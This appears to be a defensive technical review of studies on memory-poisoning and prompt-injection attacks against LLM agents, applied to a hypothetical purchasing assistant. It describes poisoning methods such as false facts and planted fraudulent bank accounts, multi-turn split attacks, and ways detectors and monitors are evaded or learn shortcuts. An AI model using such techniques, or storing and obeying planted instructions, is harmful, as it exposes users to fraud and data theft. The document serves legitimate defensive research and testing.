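Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the texts from templates. In each attack case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task whose material contains an attempt to poison the agent's memory. A judge model then checks whether the memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, a user makes a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent follows the stored instruction.

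The paper calls the first result the attack success rate, although it counts only writes. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of successful writes where the agent followed the instruction. OpenClaw and HERMES both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings.

| Attack | Cases | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw then followed it | HERMES stored it | HERMES then followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
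| Command to remember something | 600 | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 600 | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim, aimed at the summary | 600 | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact | 600 | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past task | 600 | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Poisoned procedure | 240 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
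| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that succeeded at both stages, which for false facts is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software and prompts around it. HERMES saves more readily, summarises at 2,200 characters and loads its memory automatically. A result for one agent therefore may not apply to another agent on the same model.

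The paper divides the attacks into strong-signal and weak-signal attacks. A strong-signal attack contains a pattern a classifier could find in the incoming text, such as a web page's instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. A weak-signal attack has no such pattern. In the paper's example, a guide to an office network describes re-entering a password on the attacker's site as standard procedure. The guide doesn't ask the agent to store anything, but the agent may save the statement as a useful fact. Pai's camouflaged passages posed the same difficulty in documents.

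For the purchasing assistant, the strong-signal version would be an email that tells it to remember a new account for the supplier. The weak-signal version would state only that the supplier has a new account.

### What four defences caught

Dash and colleagues ran four prompt injection defences on the incoming texts. PIGuard is the small classifier from the earlier tests. CommandSans uses another small model, DataFilter uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and PromptArmor prompts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether a text contains an injection.

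| Defence | All attacks (TPR) | Harmless texts (FPR) | Strong-signal attacks | Weak-signal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
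| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

DataFilter did worse than chance on this test, flagging harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor did best, but its detection rate fell from 84.44% on strong-signal attacks to 42.50% on weak-signal ones. The gap between commands and false facts may be larger than this, because the strong-signal group also includes the repeated claims, and their templates let some of them blend into the document's ordinary prose.

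The paper doesn't give its sample sizes, but most of its percentages fit 180 strong-signal attacks, 120 weak-signal attacks and 300 harmless texts. If those counts are right, PromptArmor's 1.00% FPR is three false alarms, and the true rate could be close to 3%.

Retraining on memory attacks had mixed results, though the paper concludes that it brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. CommandSans caught more attacks, and its FPR fell from 45.00% to 8.67%. PIGuard caught more than twice as many weak-signal attacks as before, but its FPR rose sixteenfold, so part of the gain may come from flagging more of everything. A comparison at the same FPR would show whether it does. PromptArmor became slightly worse on both measures. After the changes, all three still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, which supports the paper's main point that checking the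 input isn't enough.

The attack rates come from one model, and the test supplied email, Slack and web page text in a labelled block instead of through a real tool call. The purchasing team can therefore use the rates to choose which attacks to try, but not to predict how often those attacks will succeed against its own agents.

### GhostWriter's polite emails

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even wider gap. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches a personal assistant through an email or a calendar invitation. They wrote 16 scenarios, each with a directive version that contains explicit instructions in an authoritative tone and a descriptive version that contains polite requests or false claims.

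Using PromptArmor's method with a ChatGPT model, Torres and colleagues caught 85% of the directive texts and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter caught none of either kind. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 16 scenarios, and one catch in 16 would be about 6%. The paper reports no false positive rate for this comparison. But the drop is too large to be chance, and they noticed that the ChatGPT model tended to flag authoritative language.

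The missed texts mattered because the agents stored about 98% of the attacks in memory, across five memory systems and four models. Poisoned memories then changed what the agent did about 60% of the time on average. This activation rate was lowest for ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks instead of facts, ranging from 28% to 63%. Torres and colleagues suggest that agents treated those examples as less authoritative than stored facts.

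GhostWriter also tested an ordinary injection from AgentDojo. The agents stored it about as often as GhostWriter's own texts, but it affected a later session at most 16.7% of the time, partly because later requests rarely retrieved it. A team that tests memory only with ordinary injections could therefore think its agents are much safer than they are.

### Injection rates on 2026 models

Newer models can store an attack just as readily. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user. The memory concerned the user's beliefs, preferences or character in 500 pairs, and an agent's actions, such as where to upload files, in the other 200. The researchers used an automated search to find an attack template that worked with many documents and false memories.

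The table shows the share of attacks that entered memory when no defence was added. In some systems, the assistant writes its own memories with a tool. In others, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep.

| Model | Preferences, assistant writes | Actions, assistant writes | Preferences, manager writes | Actions, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
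| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

(The paper's commentary gives 82.2% for DeepSeek, but its table gives 96.2%.) A separate manager lowered every rate, probably because the attack had to get past two models. It had to influence the assistant's reply, and then the manager had to select it as worth keeping. The manager isn't a reliable filter, though, since changing its underlying model changed the overall rate by a factor of 2.6.

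For some models, the results depended heavily on the attack used. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 4.2% of the preference cases when it appeared in a fake user review, and in 99.8% when the attack used the optimised template. A team that tested only the fake review would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 was safe.

Pulipaka and colleagues then placed poisoned memories in the models' context and gave them new tasks. Agents followed the memory in 60% to 89% of runs when the task was related to it, but in only 6% to 17% when it was unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in both cases, but it still followed related memories in 60% of runs, whereas it had stored only 6.5% of action memories. This supports Wang's suggestion that Claude models resist poisoning better when writing to memory than when reading from it. The payments agent could still be at risk if it runs on Claude but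 reads records that another model wrote.

When a manager selected the memories to retrieve, attacks succeeded at every step from storage to action in 60% to 66% of related agent tasks on the GPT, Gemini and Kimi models, and in 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Prompt hardening

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the assistant in its system prompt not to form memories from outside content. One version was a simple rule, and an automated search produced a stronger one. A third defence combined the simple rule with markers around untrusted text. The researchers then revised the attack against each defence. These are the results for preference memories when the assistant does its own writing:

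| Model | No defence | Simple rule | Optimised rule | Optimised rule, revised attack | Rule and markers, revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
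| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

No single prompt worked best on every model. The optimised rule held up well on GPT-5.4 but poorly on Kimi, while the rule with markers did the reverse. These rates may also be too low, because the revised attack sometimes did worse than the original and a real attacker could try both. DeepSeek, for example, stored 68.2% of the original attacks despite the rule and markers.

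Under both the simple and the optimised rule, the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save. That doesn't show whether they still learned useful facts from documents. A purchasing assistant that never stores anything from an email would also miss a supplier's new phone number, so the team should test for that too.

A hardened prompt also doesn't ensure that the model reports an attack. When GPT-5.5 stored nothing, it usually answered the user's question without mentioning the attack, even in a case where its reasoning had identified the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often refused openly. If a model ignores an attack without reporting it, the malicious document can stay in the firm's files until a different agent reads it.

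Pulipaka and colleagues used probes on models' activations to detect attacks, and the probes reached an AUC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. But the attacks shared an optimised style of instruction, and the probes may have learned to recognise that style. The result is therefore weak evidence that probes would detect false facts that contain no instruction.

### A detector that reads only tool calls

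A detector at the action stage could ignore the text and look for a suspicious order of events. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the sequence of an agent's tool calls reveals a poisoned memory. The attacks stored a false rule that would make the agent send information to an outsider in a later session. The main detection rule flagged any session in which the agent read from memory and then sent an email.

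In all 289 successful attacks where the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged memory call, it read from memory before sending an email or sharing a document. These attacks covered four models and 87 scenario configurations.

The pattern disappeared when the software put the poisoned text into the agent's context instead of letting the agent fetch it from memory. In one experiment, neither the write nor the read appeared as a tool call, and the detector caught none of the 53 successful attacks. In another, the read wasn't logged, but the agent usually saved the rule with a logged call. A second check, which looked for a save followed by a send, caught 24 of the 28 attacks but also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions.

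A follow-up test showed that the reads were missing because the store didn't hold the address. GPT-4.1 fetched the address from memory in all 108 runs where the store contained it, even with a copy already in context, and in none of the 108 runs where the store didn't. This contradicted Leong's earlier interpretation that the agents chose to skip the reads because they already had the address in context.

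The main rule raised too many false alarms to use, even where it could detect the attacks. On harmless tasks with 13 models, it flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of sessions. If one session in 100 contained an attack, fewer than 4% of the rule's alarms would be real. Checking whether the email went outside the firm flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in a test, and combining both checks still flagged 45%. The purchasing assistant's normal job is to read a supplier's record and then pay the supplier, so a rule of this kind would flag every invoice.

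Leong also trained a classifier on 19 features of the call sequence, which reached an AUC of 0.99. But its negative examples were failed attacks, not harmless sessions, and the 2,520 runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of features. A lookup table of those combinations did as well as the classifier. When Leong held out whole combinations, accuracy fell to that of always guessing the more common label. The current version of the preprint withdraws an earlier recommendation to use this detector as a first filter.

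The study is still useful for deciding what to log. A log of tool calls would include OpenClaw's memory searches but not the automatic loading by HERMES, the more vulnerable agent in MPBench. Leong points out that common logging standards already have a separate event type for memory reads by the software itself. If the purchasing team records those events with the source of each entry, it can trace a payment back to a stored record, though the log alone won't show that the record was malicious.

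### Does detection belong on the write path?

Dash and colleagues argue that defences should check memory writes instead of incoming text, but they don't test this approach. The argument is plausible because a write check can work without recognising an attack. In the purchasing assistant, ordinary code could stop any change to an existing supplier's account number until an employee confirms it, however normal the email looked. An input detector could also compare an email with the supplier's record, but it would have to do so for every email, before it was clear which details the agent would save.

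Torres and colleagues provide some evidence with a defence called AM-Sentry. A language model scores each proposed memory before it enters the store, and a formula decides whether to keep it. The middle of its three versions uses

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. "Type" is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. "Origin" is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

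With these numbers, an instruction in an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. A new bank account from the same sender, scored as contact information, gets 0.08. If the model rates the account as essential for future tasks, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, so AM-Sentry stores it. No false fact, contact detail or preference can reach the vulnerability limit. This version therefore has the same weakness as the input detectors, because it mainly detects instructions. It still let in at least 70% of the descriptive attacks with the ChatGPT and Gemini models.

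In the strictest version, a model scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories, and rejects it immediately if the risk is too high. A second model checks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. An average of 15% of the descriptive attacks got into memory with the ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but 77% did with Llama 3.1 8B, so the check needs a capable model.

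Torres and colleagues also added a screen that checks memories when the agent retrieves them. With both this screen and the write check, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with the three stronger models, and 20% did with Llama. Llama had let most of the attacks into memory, so the read screen probably stopped many of them. This is a reason not to rely on the write check alone.

These results show that checking memory writes can work, but they don't show that the improvement came from checking at that point. The input test used a ChatGPT model to judge whether a text was a prompt injection. AM-Sentry assessed what could happen if the agent stored the text, and also considered who had sent it. The same questions might have worked on the incoming emails. A fair comparison would use the same model, questions and source information to check both emails and memory writes.

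AM-Sentry's effect on normal use is also uncertain. Torres and colleagues found little loss of usefulness in a simulated working week, but they didn't report the share of legitimate memories that AM-Sentry rejected. They chose the weights by intuition and didn't revise the attacks to get around the checks. An attacker who knows that contradictions raise suspicion might, for example, target a supplier that isn't in memory yet.

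A write check also has to cover every route into memory. A check on the assistant's memory tool misses a summary that a separate manager writes afterwards, or a procedure that the agent saves as a file. If the summary keeps only the supplier's name and the new account number, the check can't trace them to an outside email unless the software passes along their source. The team should therefore keep the input detector, which scans the original wording, and give the write check a link to the source.

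### Run the test over two sessions

The purchasing team can test its system's memory by starting each run from the same clean copy of the store. The team plants the same false account number through every route that writes to memory, once as a command to remember it and once as a plain statement. It also needs harmless versions, such as a real account change that an employee has confirmed. To test summaries, the team must run the session until the software produces one. To test procedures, it must run the agent until it finishes a task that it selects for saving.

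During the test, the detectors should record their verdicts without blocking anything. If the input detector blocked the attacks it caught, the team would not learn whether the write check would catch them too. After the session, the team compares the store with the clean copy and searches for the account number, since a summary may have changed the words around it.

The team then starts a new session with no trace of the original email and asks the assistant to pay that supplier. It should also try an unrelated task to see whether the poisoned record appears there too. For each attack, the team notes whether the agent stored the number, whether it was later retrieved, whether the payments agent used it and which detectors flagged the attack.

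Suppose the agent stores 60 of 100 false statements. If the input detector flags 5 of those 60, the write check flags 40, and both flag 3 of the same statements, together they catch 42. The team should follow the other 18 into the second session. It should also measure the write check's false positive rate on legitimate new memories, and count genuine account changes separately because the check is most likely to reject those.

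A write check misses entries that were already in memory when the team installed it, so the team should run the detector over the whole store at the start and again whenever the detector changes. If stored bank details have no recorded source, someone should phone the supplier to confirm them.

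## Test attacks spread over several turns

A detector that checks one message at a time can miss an attack even if it reads every message, because each message may look harmless alone. In the purchasing assistant, an employee trying to get a large payment past the approval limit could ask in separate messages how the limit works, whether it applies to each invoice, and whether a supplier may bill a job in stages. A new employee might ask the same questions with no intention of evading the limit.

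An outsider can also split an attack into parts. An email might say that the supplier's current bank details are on its website, and a page on the website might list a fraudulent account. Neither text contains a command, and a detector that scores them separately will miss the connection between them.

### Eight weak clues

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and each of its eight messages is of a kind that is three times likelier in an attack than in a harmless conversation. By Bayes' rule,

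odds after the messages = odds before × 3 × 3 × ... (once for each message)

The odds start at 1 to 999. One message raises them to 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3%. All eight raise them to 6,561 to 999, or 87%.

| Messages combined | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 42% | 69% | 87% |

If an attack is spread over eight messages that each score 0.3%, a detector that scores each message alone never raises an alarm. Lowering its threshold doesn't help much. If it then flags 3% of messages in attacks and 1% in harmless conversations, it will flag at least one message in 22% of eight-message attacks and in 8% of harmless conversations of the same length.

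The multiplication assumes that the messages are independent once we know whether the conversation is an attack. Real messages are not independent, because someone who has asked about the approval limit is likely to ask about it again, whether or not they are attacking. If the eight messages amount to only four independent clues, the probability is 7.5%, and if they all repeat the same clue, it stays at 0.3%.

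An attacker can also add ordinary messages to lower the detector's estimate that an attack is under way. If the detector treats each of five such messages as half as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, its estimate falls from 87% to 17%. Ignoring all evidence of harmlessness would prevent this, but then the estimate could only rise, so a long enough harmless conversation would eventually set off an alarm.

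### Steering users and planted pieces

Studies of detection over several turns mostly cover attacks by the user, who reads every answer and can adapt the next message. A third party who plants pieces of an attack in web pages or emails usually can't see the conversation and can't be sure that the agent will read the pieces in order. A detector on user input would receive the user's whole attack but none of the planted pieces.

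*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) tests only attacks by users trying to get unsafe content out of a chatbot. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks. In MT-AgentRisk, a user splits a harmful task into requests that are each permissible. ASEval inserts one or two harmful instructions into an otherwise harmless run, so a detector could in principle recognise each instruction from its own text.

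*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does test attacks by a third party who writes in tool outputs, but the injection is complete rather than split into pieces. So none of the three studies measures detection of harmless-looking pieces planted in successive tool outputs. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* comes closer because its attacks arrived in fragments.

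Wang and colleagues also show that a defence that judges each step separately can fail against a steering user. They tested AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against handwritten rules, on the split-up tasks. It blocked nothing because no single call broke a rule, and the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

### Scanning the whole history

The simplest remedy is to give the detector the whole conversation after each message. This lets it combine clues without assuming they are independent, but the amount of computation grows quickly. In a transformer, every token attends to every other, so processing 24 turns of 256 tokens together takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer, compared with about 1.6 million when the turns are processed separately.

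The conversation history also has to fit in the classifier's context window. Conversations in Hu and colleagues' test set average 1,962 tokens, almost four times the shortest window among the classifiers that Liu tested. A classifier that truncates a long conversation loses either the final request or the earlier turns that prepare for it, depending on which end it cuts.

A detector that receives the whole history may still fail to use it. Hu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a judge on only the last four turns. They also gave it the whole conversation and asked about the user's intent, the potential harm and known attack patterns, then took a majority vote of the three answers. The results were almost the same:

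| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority vote | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, any of three answers | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained classifier, average of all turns | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Hierarchical transformer | 92.1% | 2.8% |

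### A model built for long conversations

The hierarchical transformer in the last row is Hu and colleagues' own detector. It works in two stages:

1. A small language model with 278 million parameters reads each turn separately, up to 256 tokens. It produces one vector that summarises the turn and one vector for each token.
2. A second, four-layer network compares the summaries with one another, taking account of their order and of who wrote each turn. It can also look back at individual tokens, and it produces a single probability for the conversation.

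Removing the look back at individual tokens lowered detection slightly, to 90.8%, but nearly doubled false alarms, to 5.1%. Removing the comparison between summaries lowered detection to 78.3%. The classifier in the fifth row averages all the turns, which dilutes a single revealing message among many ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks. They removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing with the training data, but 81% of the harmless test conversations still came from four public chat collections that had also supplied training data. Language models generated more than half of the attacks.

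This familiarity may matter a lot, since the averaging classifier cannot compare turns yet did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7, which had no training on this data. The lead over Claude may therefore shrink on an unfamiliar company's traffic.

The study also doesn't show whether the alarm would come in time. Hu and colleagues define early detection as the first turn at which the score passes the threshold, but they report no results for it. The detector scores finished conversations, leaving out only the assistant's last answer. In the training data, a conversation counts as an attack if any of the assistant's answers is harmful, so the detector may recognise some attacks by harmful answers the user has already received. If a team ran it after every turn, each harmless conversation would have several chances to set off an alarm, and the 2.8% would no longer apply.

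The length limits would also cause problems in the purchasing assistant. The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each, so it would lose most of a long email.

### Adding up scores over turns

A third remedy keeps a running total, so the detector needs to process only what is new. DART, the monitor that Wang and colleagues built, does this with the agent's own activations. It divides a run into segments, each consisting of a user turn or tool result together with whatever the agent wrote just before it. If *h*ᵢ is the model's activations before segment *i* and *h*ᵢ₊₁ the activations after it,

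score of segment *i* = (*h*ᵢ₊₁ − *h*ᵢ) · *u*

total after segment *t* = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*

The direction *u* points from the average change in harmless runs towards the average change in harmful ones. Wang and colleagues estimated it for each model from 30 harmless and 30 harmful runs. DART raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which they set so that it would flag 10% of a separate group of harmless runs.

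In the second formula, all the intermediate activations cancel out, so DART's total depends only on the starting point and the model's current state. Unlike the calculation with eight clues, DART keeps no separate record of each message. If the current state no longer reflects a message from twenty turns ago, the total doesn't either.

Simple addition worked poorly at first because harmless segments didn't score zero on average. In one diagnostic test, they averaged −6.0 on Qwen3-8B and −28.1 on Qwen3-32B. The total therefore fell as a run went on and always peaked at the first segment, before any attack had arrived. Wang and colleagues corrected *u* by removing the average harmless change and the main ways in which harmless changes vary. The table gives the range over six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

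| Benchmark | Attacks flagged before correction | Attacks flagged after | Harmless runs flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEval, one or two harmful segments | 7–40% | 60–85% | 0% |
| MT-AgentRisk, every turn part of the attack | 100% | 100% | 0–28% (average 12%) |

The false-positive rate in the last column is zero, but each model had only 40 harmless runs, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. The threshold should also have flagged about four of each model's 40 runs. It flagged none, which suggests that the runs used to set the threshold differed from the test runs.

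After the correction, between 84% and 87% of the flagged runs on ASEval crossed the threshold at or after the first harmful segment. The rest crossed it while everything was still harmless, so those detections were false alarms, even though the runs were attacked. Excluding them would lower a detection rate of 78%, such as Qwen3-8B's, to between 66% and 68%.

When DART raises an alarm, it quotes the highest-scoring segment in a reminder added to the agent's context. With these reminders, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. DART had flagged every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so a quarter of them succeeded despite the alarm. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful unless the agent's final response is a refusal, so an agent that sends out a confidential file and then refuses the last request would count as protected.

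DART adds only 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, but like any probe it needs access to the activations. The team would also have to repeat the correction for its own agents. Wang and colleagues found that the average harmless change mostly reflected how far a run had progressed, and that the largest variations separated tool results from user turns, so the uncorrected monitor had largely been measuring the structure of the conversation.

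### Probes that learn the shape of the conversation

Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models and examined the moments just before the agent acts. In the usual evaluation, a moment is labelled positive if the agent has just read a tool output containing an injection. All other moments in attacked runs are labelled negative, whether they come before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to another output.

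The positives and negatives then differ in other ways besides the injection. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and usually make the output longer. To measure how well these differences alone identify the positives, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, whether the latest message was a tool output, and the lengths of the prompt, the latest output and all the outputs together. The classifier had no access to the text or the activations.

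This classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Real probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four numbers about position gave an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86 on their own. A probe could therefore pass the usual evaluation without detecting any injections.

Kale and Vishwanath built better comparisons from the same moments in the same tasks:

- A **clean twin** comes from a run without an attack. In a check on four models, 85% to 89% of the pairs were identical except for the injected text.
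- A **look-alike** has the attack's formatting, including a claim to come from the user, but contains a harmless notice, such as a new time for a meeting.
- A **harmless instruction** is a plain request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- A **plain-text attack** keeps the attacker's request and drops the formatting.

They then trained new probes with clean runs and look-alikes as extra negatives and plain-text attacks as extra positives. They trained none of the probes on harmless instructions. The table shows the median share flagged across the six models at a threshold of 0.5.

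| Test case | Usual training, known applications | New training, known applications | Usual training, new applications | New training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The usual probes still ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.87 in known applications, and the new probes raised this to 0.98. In new applications the gain was small, from 0.90 to 0.92, and the new probes missed many more plain-text attacks.

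The new probes also used a different classifier, logistic regression, but this explains little of the drop in false alarms. Logistic regression trained on the usual data still flagged 59% of the clean twins and 95% of the look-alikes in known applications. The position of the clean examples mattered more than their number. In another comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs cut them only to 45%. Look-alikes fixed the formatting problem only for the format they used. The new probes still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats in known applications.

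### What the shortcuts cost at a stricter threshold

A probe can serve as a first filter that sends suspicious outputs to a slower check, such as a second language model. If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack and the threshold were 0.5, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to that check in known applications, while the new probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours for the usual probe and 21 hours for the new one.

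Few teams would accept either. When Kale and Vishwanath raised the threshold, much of the difference disappeared. The table shows the median share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that the probes flagged.

| Threshold flags 1% of normal outputs from | Usual training, known applications | New training, known applications | Usual training, new applications | New training, new applications |
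|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applications in the training data | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| The application being monitored | 86% | 94% | 87% | 74% |

A threshold this strict lies above the scores of most clean twins, so the shortcut does less harm. In a new application with its own threshold, the usual probe caught more attacks. The new classifier reached 91% with the usual data, so it accounts for most of the rise from 79% to 95%. A probe with fewer false alarms at 0.5 won't necessarily be better at the threshold the purchasing team uses.

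The training data also helped a simple word-counting classifier that read only the latest tool output. In known applications, its false-alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%. In new applications, it flagged 87% of successful attacks when its threshold was set on the application's own traffic. With a threshold carried over from training, it flagged only 38%, compared with 82% for the new probe.

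The results come from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker accounts within an application. Some detection in known applications may therefore come from recognising an account number or email address. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. Their labels record whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it follows it. On four of the six models, most of the attacks that the new probes missed in new applications were ones the agent ignored.

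Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, citing section 5.2 of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). The card's executive summary mentions additional safeguards for agents in production, which fits the claim but doesn't establish that those safeguards are probes.

### Match the conversations and time the alarms

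The purchasing team should test attacks in which a user steers the conversation over several turns separately from attacks planted in pieces. For each attack, the team should run the detector on each piece alone, then on all the pieces in one message, and then on the conversation with the pieces spread out. If the detector flags a piece alone, the case doesn't test whether it can combine evidence across turns. If it flags the combined message but misses the conversation, the spacing caused the miss. If it misses the combined message too, giving it a longer memory won't help.

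**Each attack needs a harmless conversation of equal length for comparison.** When an attack is planted in pieces, the team replays the same tool calls but replaces each piece with harmless text of similar length and format, such as a genuine notice about bank details. When the attack comes from a user steering the conversation, someone can write an honest conversation on the same subject with the same number of messages. The team should also keep the original clean run, because every replacement adds text that normal traffic might not contain.

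The team can then repeat Kale and Vishwanath's check by training a simple classifier on message counts and lengths. If this classifier can tell the attacks from the harmless conversations, the test set needs repair before anyone tests a detector on it.

The detector should run after every message without blocking anything, and the team should save each score. The team should set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless conversation in a separate set, because a single score above the threshold raises an alarm. Longer conversations have more chances to cross the threshold, so the team should report false alarms separately for short and long ones.

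Suppose the team tests 100 attacks that end in a fraudulent payment, along with 100 matched conversations that end in a genuine one. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| First alarm | Attacks | Matched harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first piece | 1 | 1 |
| After the first piece, before the payment | 52 | 2 |
| After the payment | 20 | 1 |
| Never | 27 | 96 |

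At the conversation level, the detector caught 73 of the 100 attacks and raised four false alarms. Only 52 of the 73 correct alarms could have stopped a payment for the right reason. If the team replays identical text up to the first piece of the attack, the first row of the table should be the same in both columns, so a difference there points to a mistake in the test.

**Detection delay** is the number of messages from the first piece of the attack to the first alarm after it. The team should record it for each attack and report the share caught within one message, two messages and so on, with all 100 attacks in the denominator. If the team averaged the delay over only the caught attacks, a detector that caught a few obvious ones immediately and missed the rest would score well. Even a short delay may be too long to prevent harm. In the example with eight clues, the probability is only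 42% after six messages, so an alarm set at 50% would come too late to stop a payment made after the sixth.

An agent can read an email and make a payment within one turn, so turn numbers can't always show whether an alarm came before the harmful action. The team should compare the time of the alarm with the time of the tool call in the log. If a slower model reviews each alarm, the team should use the time its verdict arrives instead, and the payment tool has to wait for that verdict.

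## Place the detectors and limit what a miss can do

Whatever detectors the purchasing team installs, the assistant should also check each payment just before it goes out. By then, a fraudulent account number must be in the payment tool's arguments, whether it came from an email, a summary, a memory record or pieces planted over several turns. Ordinary code can compare the number with the account an employee last confirmed for that supplier. The code doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it works as well on a polite false statement as on an explicit command.

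This check does nothing about attacks that steal data or distort a report, so the team still needs detectors. The table starts with the points where a miss would do the most damage.

| Order | Inspection point | Check | On an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment tool's arguments | Code compares the account with the confirmed one | Stop the payment and phone the supplier |
| 2 | Mail tool's output, with attachments | Classifier trained on tool outputs | Hold the email for an employee |
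| 3 | Writes to supplier records | Code looks for changed bank details | Keep the old record until an employee confirms |
| 4 | Web tool's output | The same classifier | Drop the page and find another source |
| 5 | Tool descriptions | Scanner at start-up, then a stored hash | Leave the tool switched off |
| 6 | Employee's request | Classifier for typed attacks | Ask the employee to confirm |
| 7 | Messages between agents | Source labels, and a detector if the relay test shows that it catches anything | Show the employee the original document |

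Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two Prompt Guard 2 models are a reasonable shortlist of detectors for the mail and web tools, because they did well on both agent benchmarks in Liu's comparison.

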